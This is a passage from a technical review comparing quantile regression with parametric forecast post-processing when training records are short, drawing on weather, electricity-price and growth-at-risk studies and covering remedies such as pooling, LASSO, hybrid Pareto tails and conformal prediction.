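Sixty-day training samples could also cause problems for EMOS when they contained extremely high wind speeds. Fitting sometimes produced a large negative location and a large scale, which ruined the forecasts. Truncation then leaves only the far right tail of the normal curve, which resembles an exponential distribution. This shape probably accommodated the extreme speeds better. Kocsis and Baran handled the problem by penalising the coefficients whenever their absolute values summed to more than 50.

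Training on 30-day windows produced unstable models at lead times beyond 10 days. The paper does not specify whether this happened to EMOS, quantile regression or both.

### Electricity prices with windows of 28 to 182 days

Lipiecki and colleagues used even fewer cases per fit, and quantile regression still did better than the parametric method. They averaged over four windows of 28 to 182 cases each. The average price forecast was the only predictor in the quantile regression, so each quantile level had two coefficients. The parametric method used the same price forecasts and windows. It centred a normal distribution on the point forecast and estimated only the standard deviation of recent errors.

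The table gives the pinball loss averaged over 99 percentiles, in euros per megawatt-hour. The last two columns show how much quantile regression changed the loss relative to the normal distribution, first over all percentiles and then over the lowest ten and highest ten together.

| Market and period | Normal errors | Quantile regression | Change, all percentiles | Change, outer percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
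| Germany, mid-2019 to 2020 | 1.408 | 1.350 | −4.1% | −12.9% |
| Germany, 2021 | 4.370 | 4.189 | −4.1% | −9.3% |
| Germany, 2022 | 10.878 | 10.651 | −2.1% | −1.1% |
| Germany, 2023 | 4.641 | 4.422 | −4.7% | −8.1% |
| Spain, mid-2019 to 2020 | 1.018 | 0.976 | −4.1% | −10.1% |
| Spain, 2021 | 4.166 | 4.034 | −3.2% | −1.6% |
| Spain, 2022 | 7.412 | 7.136 | −3.7% | −3.4% |
| Spain, 2023 | 4.735 | 4.723 | −0.3% | −3.4% |

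Quantile regression had the lower loss in all eight rows, and in five of them its advantage was larger in the outer percentiles. This is surprising because a 28-day window contains on average only 0.28 observations above the true 99th percentile. The longer windows must have made the average more stable, but even a 182-day window contains on average fewer than two such observations.

However, the normal distribution was a weak competitor because it assumed that the point forecast had no bias, that errors were symmetric and that their spread was the same for high and low prices. Quantile regression could correct for all three assumptions being wrong. EMOS corrects bias and lets the spread vary, but Lipiecki and colleagues had no comparable parametric model for price errors.

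The same comparison included a version of conformal prediction that places the quantiles symmetrically around the point forecast, at distances taken from past absolute errors. This method drops the normal shape but still assumes no bias, symmetric errors and constant spread. Its loss ranged from 2.8% below that of the normal distribution to 1.0% above it. Most of the advantage of quantile regression therefore seems to come from adjusting the centre, spread or skewness to the forecast. A parametric model with a few more coefficients might have captured much of that advantage.

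Isotonic distributional regression is more flexible than the normal distribution, since it assumes only that higher forecasts go with higher prices, but it did worse in the outer percentiles in 2021 and 2022, in both markets. Two possible reasons are sampling error and the method's inability to forecast a price above the highest in its window, which was a serious limitation during the energy crisis.

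The crisis also shows why forecasters may want a short window even when they have years of data. Lipiecki and colleagues tested a neural network that outputs the four parameters of Johnson's SU distribution. They tuned its design settings on German data from 2015 to 2018. In Germany from mid-2019 to 2020, it had the lowest loss of any method in the outer percentiles, 0.555 against 0.602 for quantile regression. In 2022, its loss over all percentiles was 26% higher than quantile regression's. Lipiecki and colleagues suggest that tuning the network more often could have helped, but a single tuning run takes weeks.

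### Monthly business and economic series

Zaborowski and colleagues compared quantile regression with normal intervals on 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. They made the point forecasts with Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, three standard methods that extrapolate a series from its own past. The baseline was the forecasting software's default normal distribution, whose standard deviation comes from each method's own formula.

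They also tested GARCH, a parametric model from finance in which the variance of the next error depends on the latest error $e_t$ and the latest variance:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+\alpha e_t^2+\gamma\sigma_t^2 .$$

If $\omega=0.2$, $\alpha=0.3$, $\gamma=0.6$ and the latest variance is 2, the next variance is 4.1 after an error of 3 and 1.4 after an error of 0. The distribution remains normal, but its spread grows after a large error.

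The table gives skill relative to the reference, averaged over lead times of 1 to 12 months. Each cell shows the result from in-sample errors, then the result from genuine forecast errors.

| Point forecasts | Quantile regression | Historical simulation | GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 4.59%, 3.48% | 3.10%, 2.58% | 2.08%, 1.15% |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.52%, 2.30% | 3.25%, 1.76% | 0.21%, 0.02% |
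| ARIMA | 4.53%, 3.91% | 3.52%, 3.15% | 2.67%, 1.78% |

Quantile regression beat GARCH in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points. It also beat historical simulation, which adds the same error quantile to every forecast, in every comparison except exponential smoothing with in-sample errors. A lack of data probably doesn't explain that exception, because quantile regression beat historical simulation when both used genuine forecast errors, with 72 fewer cases.

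These samples were short compared with daily weather data but long for a business. Each fit to genuine forecast errors used 229 to 251 cases, or about 20 years of monthly figures. Zaborowski and colleagues kept only series with at least 324 months, about 30% of the monthly series in the competition, because post-processing needs enough past errors. Their results therefore do not show how quantile regression would perform for a company with five years of sales data.

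### Growth-at-risk

Economists have compared the two approaches on data from national economies, where researchers can't lengthen the record. Growth-at-risk is a low quantile of future economic growth, usually the 5th percentile, given current conditions. Tobias Adrian and co-authors popularised estimating it with quantile regression in 2019. They found that the lower tail of US GDP growth varies much more over time than the upper tail. Most later studies predict the quantile from a single index of financial conditions.

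Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, tested Growth-at-Risk forecasts out of sample for 24 OECD countries. Quantile regression and GARCH performed similarly, and if anything the simple GARCH model with one lag, as in the equation above, was more accurate. Quantile regression gained no advantage from its additional predictors, which were measures of downside risk, including the financial conditions index.

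Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* using another kind of parametric model, a vector autoregression, which predicts several economic variables from their joint past. Their models also had stochastic volatility, meaning that the size of the shocks varies randomly over time. The models estimated tail risks about as well as quantile regression and gave somewhat better forecasts of single values and whole distributions.

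Such models can compete even though the conventional ones produce symmetric one-step forecasts. A symmetric distribution can still have a lower tail that moves more than its upper tail, a point made in the version published in 2024. For example, growth in a calm quarter might have a normal distribution with mean 3% and standard deviation 1%. If a financial crisis lowers the mean to 1% and raises the standard deviation to 2%, the 5th percentile drops from 1.4% to −2.3%, while the 95th falls only from 4.6% to 4.3%. The lower mean and wider spread both push the lower tail down but nearly cancel in the upper tail, so an unstable lower tail is not enough reason to abandon a symmetric family.

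In *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026), Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong built this mechanism into a model of 116 monthly US series from 1973 to 2023. A few common factors, such as financial conditions and inflation, drive all the series, and shocks to each factor can change its volatility. The model did better than quantile regression in the tails of inflation and financial variables, and about as well for real activity. The comparison is mainly in-sample, so it is weaker evidence about forecasting than the test by Brownlees and Souza. The model also estimates its factors from all 116 series, so the result does not isolate the effect of assuming a distribution.

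The GARCH forecasts for growth do not depend entirely on a distribution family either. *Machine-learning Growth at Risk* (Adrian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which comes from Brownlees and Souza. It is a location-scale model whose multipliers $z_\tau$ come from dividing each past error by its estimated standard deviation and resampling the results, so the errors need not be normal. Besides $z_\tau$, the model has only five coefficients, two for the mean and three for the variance. GARCH may do well on short economic records because it has so few coefficients, whether or not it assumes a normal shape.

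#### Finding predictors of the 5th percentile

Adrian and colleagues also showed in a simulation that quantile regression identifies predictors much less reliably when data are scarce. They generated data in which five predictors mattered, then applied four methods that select predictors for a quantile regression at the 5% level. With 500 observations and 110 candidates, roughly the size of a monthly US dataset, the methods found each true predictor in 88% to 97% of 1,000 simulations. With 100 observations and 220 candidates, roughly the size of a quarterly dataset, they found each in only 10% to 16%.

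The number of candidate predictors doubled as the sample shrank, so the smaller sample does not account for the whole decline. But a sample of 100 has only about five observations below the 5th percentile, and a selection method can hardly identify five predictors from five events. The simulation did not include a parametric method, so it measures the difficulty for quantile regression but does not show that a distribution fit would do better.

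Because of this result, Adrian and colleagues forecast monthly industrial production instead of quarterly GDP growth in their main analysis. This gave them 420 observations in each training window rather than 111. They accepted industrial production as a less direct measure of the economy because its growth rate had a correlation of 0.75 with GDP growth.

Forecasts for many countries give an idea of how much sampling error hurts accuracy. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) compared a quantile regression for a panel of countries with separate regressions for each country, from 2000 to 2023. The panel model reduced pinball loss in the lower tail for every country, by about 34% on average. The models also differed in other ways, but a gain this large is hard to explain unless the separate regressions were estimated poorly.

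### Experiments that vary the training length

The cleanest test would fit both methods to the same cases with progressively shorter training samples and record where their ranking changes. The weather studies that vary the training length fit EMOS but not quantile regression. They still show how much data it can take to estimate even a few coefficients.

For temperature, *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods* (2013) found that EMOS scores hardly changed once the training window exceeded 32 days, and chose a 35-day window. Longer windows gave wider prediction intervals with better coverage.

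*Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2018) found that the best training window length depends strongly on the lead time. The authors scored different lengths on the same 1,000 days and chose one that worked well at all their stations.

| Lead time | Training window for EMOS |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 40 days |
| 48 hours | 60 days |
| 120 hours | 100 days |
| 240 hours | 200 days |

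Forecasts ten days ahead have larger errors, so each past case provides less information about the right correction. In the study by Kocsis and Baran, 30-day training windows became unstable beyond day 10, which fits this pattern.

The best length also varies with the quantity being forecast and the data. For wind speed, *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts for power generation* (2021) chose 51 days. Fitting each site separately beat a single regional fit there only when the window was long enough. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) found 365 days best for wind speed, although it used the same family, a truncated normal distribution. For daily precipitation it used 1,816 days, almost five years, because so many of the observations are zero. Dry days help estimate the chance of rain but provide little information about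 how heavy the rain might be.

Parametric fits lose much of their advantage when forecasters train them specifically on extremes. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds* (2024) trained EMOS with a version of the CRPS that counts only errors above a threshold $t$:

$$\int_t^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\geq y\}\bigr)^2\,dz .$$

On a calm day, both $F(z)$ and the step function are close to 1 everywhere above the threshold, so the day contributes almost nothing to the fit. A threshold at the 90th percentile required more stations in the training sample than one at the 80th, and models trained on one year of data required more stations than those trained on the full period. With a single station, this kind of training improved little on ordinary EMOS in the upper tail. An ordinary parametric fit needs few data for the tail because calm days also help estimate its parameters,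 but it loses this advantage when the score ignores those days.

Williams (2016), in *Statistical methods for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, tested a method with few coefficients and no distribution family. It corrects the ensemble members directly with four coefficients, as many as EMOS, whereas quantile regression has a separate set for every quantile level. The method was competitive with EMOS based on a normal distribution in three case studies, including a simulation with training samples of 50 and 500 cases. This suggests that dropping the distribution family need not make forecasts much worse in itself; the larger loss comes from estimating every quantile separately.

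Williams also found that EMOS forecasts improved when they allowed for uncertainty in the estimated coefficients, which he measured by refitting the model to resampled training cases.

### What counts as short

Whether a training sample is too short for quantile regression depends on the number of coefficients $p$ and the level $\tau$, as well as the number of days. Chernozhukov and colleagues used a ratio that combines all three, namely the expected number of observations per coefficient that fall beyond the quantile.

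This ratio also gives a rough break-even point with a parametric fit. Using the earlier variance formulas for a linear equation with normal errors, the two methods have the same mean squared error when

$$b^2=\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{p\,\tau(1-\tau)}{f^2}-p-\frac{z^2}{2}\right],$$

where $b$ is the distance, in standard deviations, by which the wrong family misplaces the quantile. At the 95% level with two coefficients and $b=0.1$, the bracket is $8.94-2-1.35=5.59$, so the break-even is 559 cases. That leaves 28 observations beyond the quantile, or 14 per coefficient.

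Other quantile levels and numbers of coefficients give similar ratios. Between the 90% and 99% levels, the break-even is about 10 to 19 observations per coefficient if the parametric family misplaces the quantile by 0.1 standard deviations, and about 3 to 5 if it misplaces it by 0.2. The table shows where some of the cases above fall.

| Case | Training cases | Coefficients per level | Level | Observations beyond the quantile per coefficient |
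|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices, shortest window | 28 | 2 | 90% | 1.4 |
| Electricity prices, longest window | 182 | 2 | 90% | 9.1 |
| Monthly series | about 240 | 2 | 90% | 12 |
| Monthly series | about 240 | 2 | 99% | 1.2 |
| Quarterly GDP growth, one predictor | 111 | 2 | 5% | 2.8 |
| Simulated growth, five true predictors | 500 | 5 | 5% | 5.0 |
| Simulated growth, five true predictors | 100 | 5 | 5% | 1.0 |

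The electricity windows were short by this measure, so quantile regression probably won because the normal distribution with constant spread was badly wrong. Quarterly GDP growth has a ratio of about 3. At that ratio, quantile regression should beat a good volatility model only if the model misplaces the 5th percentile by more than about 0.2 standard deviations. Errors of about that size in the volatility models would explain the near ties in growth-at-risk.

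Like the earlier break-evens, these are only orders of magnitude. For a 60-day record and a quantile regression with two coefficients, the ratio is 3 at the 90% level and 1.5 at 95%. Sixty days is therefore short for either quantile unless the parametric alternative is clearly wrong. At the median, where observations are dense, the same formula gives a break-even of about 114 cases for $b=0.1$ and 29 for $b=0.2$, so 60 days may be long enough for the centre of the distribution but far too short for its tails.

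## How can quantile regression be made to work with little data?

When the record is short, too few observations fall beyond the outer quantiles to estimate all of quantile regression's coefficients well. A forecaster can look for more cases, estimate fewer coefficients, assume a shape for the tails only, or correct the quantiles after fitting them. Each of these remedies relies on an assumption to make up for the missing data.

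### More cases from other sites and dates

A forecaster can pool sites by fitting one regression to the data from all of them. With 60 past forecasts per site and two coefficients, one site has only 1.5 observations per coefficient above the 95% quantile, while 20 sites together have 30 per coefficient. But the forecaster has to assume that a given forecast implies the same distribution of outcomes at every site. Clustering relaxes this assumption by pooling only sites with a similar climate or similar past errors. Kocsis and Baran used clustering to fit spline curves to 60 days of wind data.

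Pooled cases are worth less than their number suggests, because one storm can cause errors at many stations at once. Let $r$ be the correlation between two stations in whether their outcomes exceed the quantile. Then $K$ stations are worth about

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Suppose the errors are normal and have a correlation of 0.3 between any two stations. At the 95% level $r$ is then about 0.1, so a cluster of 92 stations, the average size in Kocsis and Baran's study, is worth about nine. For a short record that is still a large gain.

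Pooling data across stations removes local corrections from a quantile regression, as it does from EMOS. In Rasp and Lerch's temperature forecasts, fitting one EMOS equation to all stations instead of one per station raised the mean CRPS by 12%.

The forecaster can keep some of that detail by estimating the mean and standard deviation of the errors at each station, standardising the errors with them, and pooling only the standardised errors. Suppose the 95th percentile of the pooled standardised errors is 1.8. At a sheltered station with a mean error (observation minus forecast) of −1 m/s and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, a forecast of 8 m/s has a 95th percentile of 8 − 1 + 1.8 × 1.5 = 9.7 m/s. At an exposed station with a mean error of 0.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 2.5 m/s, the same forecast has a 95th percentile of 13.0 m/s. Sixty cases are enough to estimate each station's mean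 and standard deviation fairly well, and the stations share only the shape of the error distribution.

Pooling lead times works similarly, with lead time as a predictor. It assumes that the quantiles change smoothly with lead time. It also adds little independent information, because forecasts for 24 and 30 hours ahead often miss the same weather system.

Reforecasts rerun today's model for past dates. They lengthen the record at a single site, so they preserve local detail. Weather services keep upgrading their models, so an archive of old forecasts would mix the errors of several versions. Twelve years of daily reforecasts provide about 4,380 cases, of which about 44 on average fall beyond the 99th percentile, compared with 0.6 in a 60-day record.

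Reforecasts take a lot of computing, so services often run them with fewer members or only on some dates. The outer percentiles of a smaller ensemble are noisier, so a regression trained on them tends to give those percentiles too little weight when the forecaster applies it to the full ensemble. Reforecasts can't supply missing observations, so they don't help at a solar plant that opened last spring. They also don't help much with electricity prices, because rerunning a model on 2019 data gives its errors in the 2019 market rather than the current one.

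### Fewer coefficients

Electricity price studies show how much harm unnecessary coefficients can do. In *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) trained the same small neural network 25 times on German prices, producing forecasts that differed only because training is partly random. They sorted each hour's forecasts from lowest to highest and used them as predictors in a quantile regression fitted to the latest 364 days. This gives 26 coefficients per quantile level, with only 0.7 observations per coefficient beyond the 95% level.

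Similar predictors make the problem worse. Weights of 5 and −4 on two nearly identical forecasts may fit the training sample very well. If both forecasts are 50 euros, the weighted sum is also 50 euros, but if the forecast with weight 5 rises to 52, the sum jumps to 60.

Averaging the forecasts first, as in the quantile regression machine, avoids the problem. Another remedy is the LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the pinball loss:

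$$\min_{\beta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_\tau\!\left(y_i-\beta_{0}-\sum_{j}\beta_{j}x_{ij}\right)+\lambda\sum_{j}|\beta_{j}| .$$

The penalty shrinks the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer predictors.

Lipiecki and Uniejewski proposed a third remedy: forbidding negative weights, which rules out weights of 5 and −4. This constraint assumes that no quantile of the price falls when one of the forecasts rises, as in isotonic distributional regression. The table gives the average pinball loss over 99 percentiles, in euros per megawatt-hour.

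| Method | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression on 25 forecasts | 1.633 | 4.705 | 11.763 | 5.396 | 7.782 |
| Quantile regression on their average | 1.550 | 4.341 | 11.013 | 5.266 | 7.607 |
| LASSO | 1.521 | 4.219 | 11.003 | 5.103 | 7.492 |
| Nonnegative weights | 1.521 | 4.225 | 11.014 | 5.134 | 7.482 |
| Historical simulation | 1.541 | 4.541 | 11.272 | 5.728 | 7.759 |

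In every year except 2023, unrestricted quantile regression had the highest loss of the seven methods tested, higher even than that of historical simulation, which estimates a single number per level. Averaging first lowered quantile regression's loss by 2% to 8%, and using the LASSO lowered it by 4% to 10%.

The gains were largest in the tails, where sampling error is greatest. The LASSO lowered the pinball loss by 28% at the ends of the 98% interval, compared with 9% at the ends of the 80% interval. It used about three of the 25 forecasts on average, and the method with nonnegative weights used between three and four. Both gave more weight to the highest forecasts for the upper quantiles and to the lowest for the lower ones. Averaging the forecasts first loses this distinction.

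Nonnegative weights have the practical advantage that there is no $\lambda$ to choose. Computing one day's forecasts took Lipiecki and Uniejewski about 20 seconds with this method and about 600 seconds with the LASSO, for which they tried 20 values of $\lambda$ at every level.

Uniejewski and Weron had earlier tested the LASSO on Polish and Nordic prices, in a study that forms part of Uniejewski's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting wholesale electricity prices to support decision-making in power companies* (2023). The 25 predictors came from one regression model, fitted to windows of 56 to 728 days, and the training sample for the quantiles was again 364 days. With the best $\lambda$, the LASSO's pinball loss was 2.1% lower than the best alternative's in Poland and about 3% lower in the Nordic market.

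A forecaster could not have known that $\lambda$ in advance, but two automatic rules did about as well. One was cross-validation, which scores each $\lambda$ on blocks of days left out of the fit. The other was the Bayesian information criterion, which adds

$$\frac{\log(n)\,\log(p)}{2n}$$

to the logarithm of the training loss for each nonzero weight, where $p$ is the number of candidate predictors. With 364 cases and 25 candidates this comes to 0.026, so an extra forecast has to lower the training loss by about 2.6% to be worth including.

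Calibration improved less clearly. Uniejewski and Weron tested the coverage of the 90% intervals for each hour of the day. With the information criterion, the intervals passed at the 1% significance level for 12 of 24 hours in Poland and 17 in the Nordic market, compared with 11 and 15 when they averaged the forecasts first.

The LASSO also needs predictors in comparable units. Price forecasts meet this condition, but a forecaster who combines temperature, past demand and the day of the week should standardise them first.

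#### Smoothing

Smoothed quantile regression changes the loss and leaves the number of weights alone. It replaces each past outcome by a narrow normal distribution centred on it and minimises the expected pinball loss, which rounds off the corner at zero. Uniejewski (2023), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, set the standard deviation of these narrow distributions, the bandwidth, to

$$H=1.06\,\sigma\,n^{-1/5},$$

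where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the training errors. For his 182-day training samples, $H$ is $0.37\sigma$. If the errors are normal, smoothing then widens the intervals by a factor of $\sqrt{1+0.37^2}$, or about 7%. This counteracts the tendency of quantile regression to give intervals that are too narrow after a short record, and the effect fades as $n$ grows.

The predictors were five price forecasts for each hour, and the test ran from mid-2017 to 2023. For comparison, Uniejewski fitted Johnson's SU distribution to the errors of the average forecast. Losses in the table are averages over 99 percentiles.

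| Method | Loss, Germany | Loss, Spain | Coverage of 90% intervals, Germany | Coverage of 90% intervals, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's SU errors | 5.860 | 3.717 | 87.2% | 87.1% |
| Quantile regression on five forecasts | 5.869 | 3.727 | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| The same, smoothed | 5.844 | 3.713 | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| Quantile regression on their average | 5.805 | 3.700 | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| The same, smoothed | 5.791 | 3.691 | 87.6% | 88.0% |
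| Average of five separate regressions | 5.785 | 3.681 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| The same, smoothed | 5.782 | 3.679 | 88.1% | 88.6% |

Quantile regression performed slightly worse than the parametric fit in both markets when it used a weight for each forecast, but better when it used a single predictor, so the ranking on these 182-day samples depended on the number of coefficients. Smoothing lowered the loss by at most 0.4% but raised coverage by two to three percentage points. Every method's 90% intervals were still too narrow.

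A different kind of smoothing works across quantile levels. Neighbouring levels have similar true coefficients, but separate regressions ignore this. The forecaster can instead require each coefficient to follow a smooth curve, for example

$$\beta_{j,\tau}=a_j+b_j z_\tau+c_j z_\tau^2,\qquad z_\tau=\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

and estimate $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$ by minimising the pinball loss over all levels together. With an intercept and one predictor, this takes six numbers instead of 198 for 99 levels. Without the squared term, it is the normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are linear in the forecast. The squared term allows skewness, although a large $c_j$ can make the quantiles cross far out in a tail. Smoothing across levels thus buys stability by moving part of the way back to a parametric family.

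#### Averaging distributions

The best results in the table come from fitting a separate regression to each of the five forecasts and averaging the five CDFs. Each regression has few coefficients, and averaging partly cancels the regressions' sampling errors.

Averaging CDFs also widens the forecast when the distributions disagree. Suppose one regression gives a uniform distribution from 40 to 50 euros and another gives one from 46 to 56. Averaging their quantiles gives a uniform distribution from 43 to 53, with a 90% interval 9 euros wide. Averaging their CDFs gives a 90% interval from 41 to 55, or 14 euros wide. The extra width helps when each regression's intervals are too narrow. In the study by Uniejewski and Weron, averaging the CDFs of 25 regressions gave 90% intervals that contained 90.45% of Polish prices but were clearly too wide for Nordic ones.

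The same method can combine training windows of different lengths, as Lipiecki and colleagues did with windows of 28 to 182 days. Short windows adapt quickly to a changed market, while long ones give steadier estimates, and forecasters rarely know in advance which advantage will matter more.

Averaging quantile regression with other methods can also help. In an example included with their software, Lipiecki and Weron forecast German prices throughout 2023 from training windows of only 56 days. Quantile regression on four price forecasts had a CRPS of 9.99, conformal prediction 9.82 and isotonic distributional regression 9.75. The average of the three distributions had a CRPS of 9.25, about 5% below the best single method, so quantile regression may be worth including even when it is the weakest method on its own.

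### A parametric shape only in the tails

A hybrid method uses quantile regression where observations are dense and a parametric distribution where there are few or none. The usual choice for the tail is the generalised Pareto distribution. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow it. This gives it a theoretical basis that a normal tail usually lacks.

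Suppose quantile regression gives a threshold $u$ at level $\tau_u$. The quantile at a higher level $\tau$ is then

$$q_\tau=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau_u}{1-\tau}\right)^{\xi}-1\right],$$

where the scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the excesses and the shape $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential. The table shows the results for a 95th percentile of 15 m/s and a scale of 1.5 m/s.

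| Shape $\xi$ | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4 m/s | 20.9 m/s |
| 0.1 | 17.6 m/s | 22.2 m/s |
| 0.3 | 18.1 m/s | 26.2 m/s |

With 400 cases, about 20 outcomes exceed the 95th percentile, and all of them help to estimate the tail, whereas a direct estimate of the 99th percentile depends on about four. But 20 excesses give only a rough estimate of the shape parameter $\xi$. If $\xi$ is 0.1, the standard error of its maximum likelihood estimate is about 0.25, so the data could hardly rule out any row of the table. The 99th percentile is still fairly reliable because it differs by only 0.7 m/s between the rows, but the 99.9th percentile depends largely on the assumed tail shape. A lower threshold provides more excesses, but the generalised Pareto distribution may fit them less well.

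Browell and Fasiolo use a hybrid of this kind to forecast British net electricity demand (demand minus local renewable generation). Chęć and colleagues note that letting the tail vary with predictors gives sharper intervals, which also help operators set reserves more efficiently.

Extreme quantile regression networks extend the idea to more complicated relations. Pasche and Engelke (2024) first estimate a moderately high quantile, then train a neural network to predict the scale and shape of the tail from current conditions. Besher and colleagues cite this work as an example of flood forecasting. The network has many more weights than a constant tail has parameters, so it suits long records with few extremes better than short records.

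The rainfall forests of Taillardat and colleagues use a parametric distribution differently. The extended generalised Pareto distribution, which lets them forecast more rain than the training sample contains, replaces the forest's whole forecast distribution and not only its tail. On wet days its CDF is

$$\left[1-\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right]^{\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ mainly shapes the light amounts and $\xi$ the heavy ones. The forest supplies the chance of a dry period directly. Three weighted averages of its quantiles then determine $\kappa$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$, which avoids a slow numerical search for every forecast.

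For example, suppose the chance of no rain is 60%, $\kappa$ is 0.8, $\sigma$ is 4 mm and $\xi$ is 0.2. The 99th percentile is then 20 mm and the 99.9th is 43 mm, even if the largest amount in the forest's leaves was 18 mm. The method still uses the forest to select relevant past cases, so it needs enough of them.

Forecasters often reduce the amount of data they need by assuming the same tail shape at all sites. Taillardat and colleagues considered this unreasonable given France's varied climate and, in their EMOS version, estimated the shape separately for each station from its long-run rainfall. A hybrid tail is much harder to verify than to build because, as they also point out, there are too few extreme events to measure the calibration of extreme forecasts.

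Economists use another hybrid to turn a few quantiles into a full distribution. In their 2019 growth-at-risk study, Adrian and co-authors estimated the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles of future growth by quantile regression. They then chose the skewed t distribution whose quantiles came closest to those estimates. The skewed t has four parameters, which set its location, scale, skewness and tail weight.

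The fitted skewed t curve gives a probability for any range of growth, including values beyond the outer quantiles. But it has four parameters and is fitted to only four quantiles, so it can usually pass very close to all the estimates and reproduces a poor estimate of the 5th percentile instead of correcting it. Fitting the same curve to more quantiles, with more weight on the central ones, would reduce this error, but the 5th percentile would then depend more on the assumption that growth follows a skewed t distribution.

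### Corrections based on past errors

Adding past error quantiles to the forecast (historical simulation) needs very little data but doesn't account for changes in the error distribution between forecasts. Basic conformal prediction has the same limitation, and because it uses absolute errors, every interval is symmetric around the forecast.

This symmetry is harmful when the forecast is biased. Chęć and colleagues compared both methods with quantile regression on the grid operator's biased demand forecasts for New England, using four years of training data. The average pinball loss was 162.5 for conformal prediction, 93.9 for historical simulation and 86.2 for quantile regression with one predictor. With an improved point forecast, the losses were 55.7, 55.7 and 55.3. Historical simulation is therefore almost as accurate as quantile regression when the point forecast is good and the size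 of its errors hardly varies.

When the spread does vary, a forecaster can keep the changing widths from quantile regression and correct only their calibration. Conformalised quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in 2019, does this in four steps for a 90% interval:

1. Set aside some of the past cases and fit the 5% and 95% quantiles to the others.
2. For each case set aside, compute the score $\max(q_{0.05}-y,\;y-q_{0.95})$. It is positive if the outcome $y$ lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside.
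3. Sort the $n$ scores and take the one in position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $c$.
4. For a new forecast, lower the 5% quantile by $c$ and raise the 95% quantile by $c$.

Suppose the forecaster sets aside 19 cases of wind speed. In one case, the interval is 6 to 11 m/s and the outcome is 12.1, so the score is 1.1. An outcome of 9 would have scored −2. If the five highest of the 19 scores are 1.9, 1.1, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, four outcomes lie outside their intervals, and the raw coverage is 15 out of 19, or 79%. Since $0.9\times 20=18$, $c$ is the 18th lowest score, 1.1. A new interval of 7.6 to 14.2 m/s becomes 6.5 to 15.3. If the original intervals had been too wide, $c$ would have been negative and would have narrowed them.

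The coverage guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new case's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th when it is sorted with the 19 old scores. The interval contains the outcome if the new score is no higher than the 18th-lowest old score, which has a probability of at least 18/20. This holds for any error distribution and any quantile model, though a bad model gives needlessly wide intervals.

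Lipiecki and Weron describe a version that corrects one quantile at a time. It subtracts the forecast $\tau$-quantile from each past outcome, then adds the $\tau$-quantile of those differences to the next forecast. This amounts to historical simulation with a quantile forecast in place of the point forecast. It corrects each end of an interval separately, whereas the four steps above guarantee only the total coverage and may leave most of the misses on one side.

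Forecast cases are seldom exchangeable. Seasons change, weather services upgrade their models, and prices in 2022 did not resemble those in 2019. In Uniejewski's test on electricity prices, the 90% intervals from basic conformal prediction contained 87.8% of outcomes in Germany and 87.6% in Spain, which was closer to the target than ordinary quantile regression came. Despite this better coverage, conformal prediction had the highest, and therefore worst, pinball loss of the nine methods in Germany.

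The guarantee also covers only average coverage. Intervals that contain 98% of outcomes in summer and 82% in winter satisfy a 90% guarantee if the seasons have equally many cases. The average is also taken over all the samples that the forecaster might have set aside, so even with exchangeable cases, coverage can be lower for a particular sample. With 19 cases, true coverage has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 99 cases, the chance is under 1%.

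When the record is short, setting those cases aside leaves few for fitting. Setting aside 19 of 60 days leaves 41, which reduces the expected number of observations beyond the 95% quantile from three to about two. The guarantee requires more cases at higher levels, from at least nine for a finite 90% interval to at least 99 for a finite 99% interval. Historical simulation and basic conformal prediction don't require setting cases aside when the point forecasts already exist. As Lipiecki and Weron note, the errors of those forecasts are already out of sample, so all 60 can be used for the correction.
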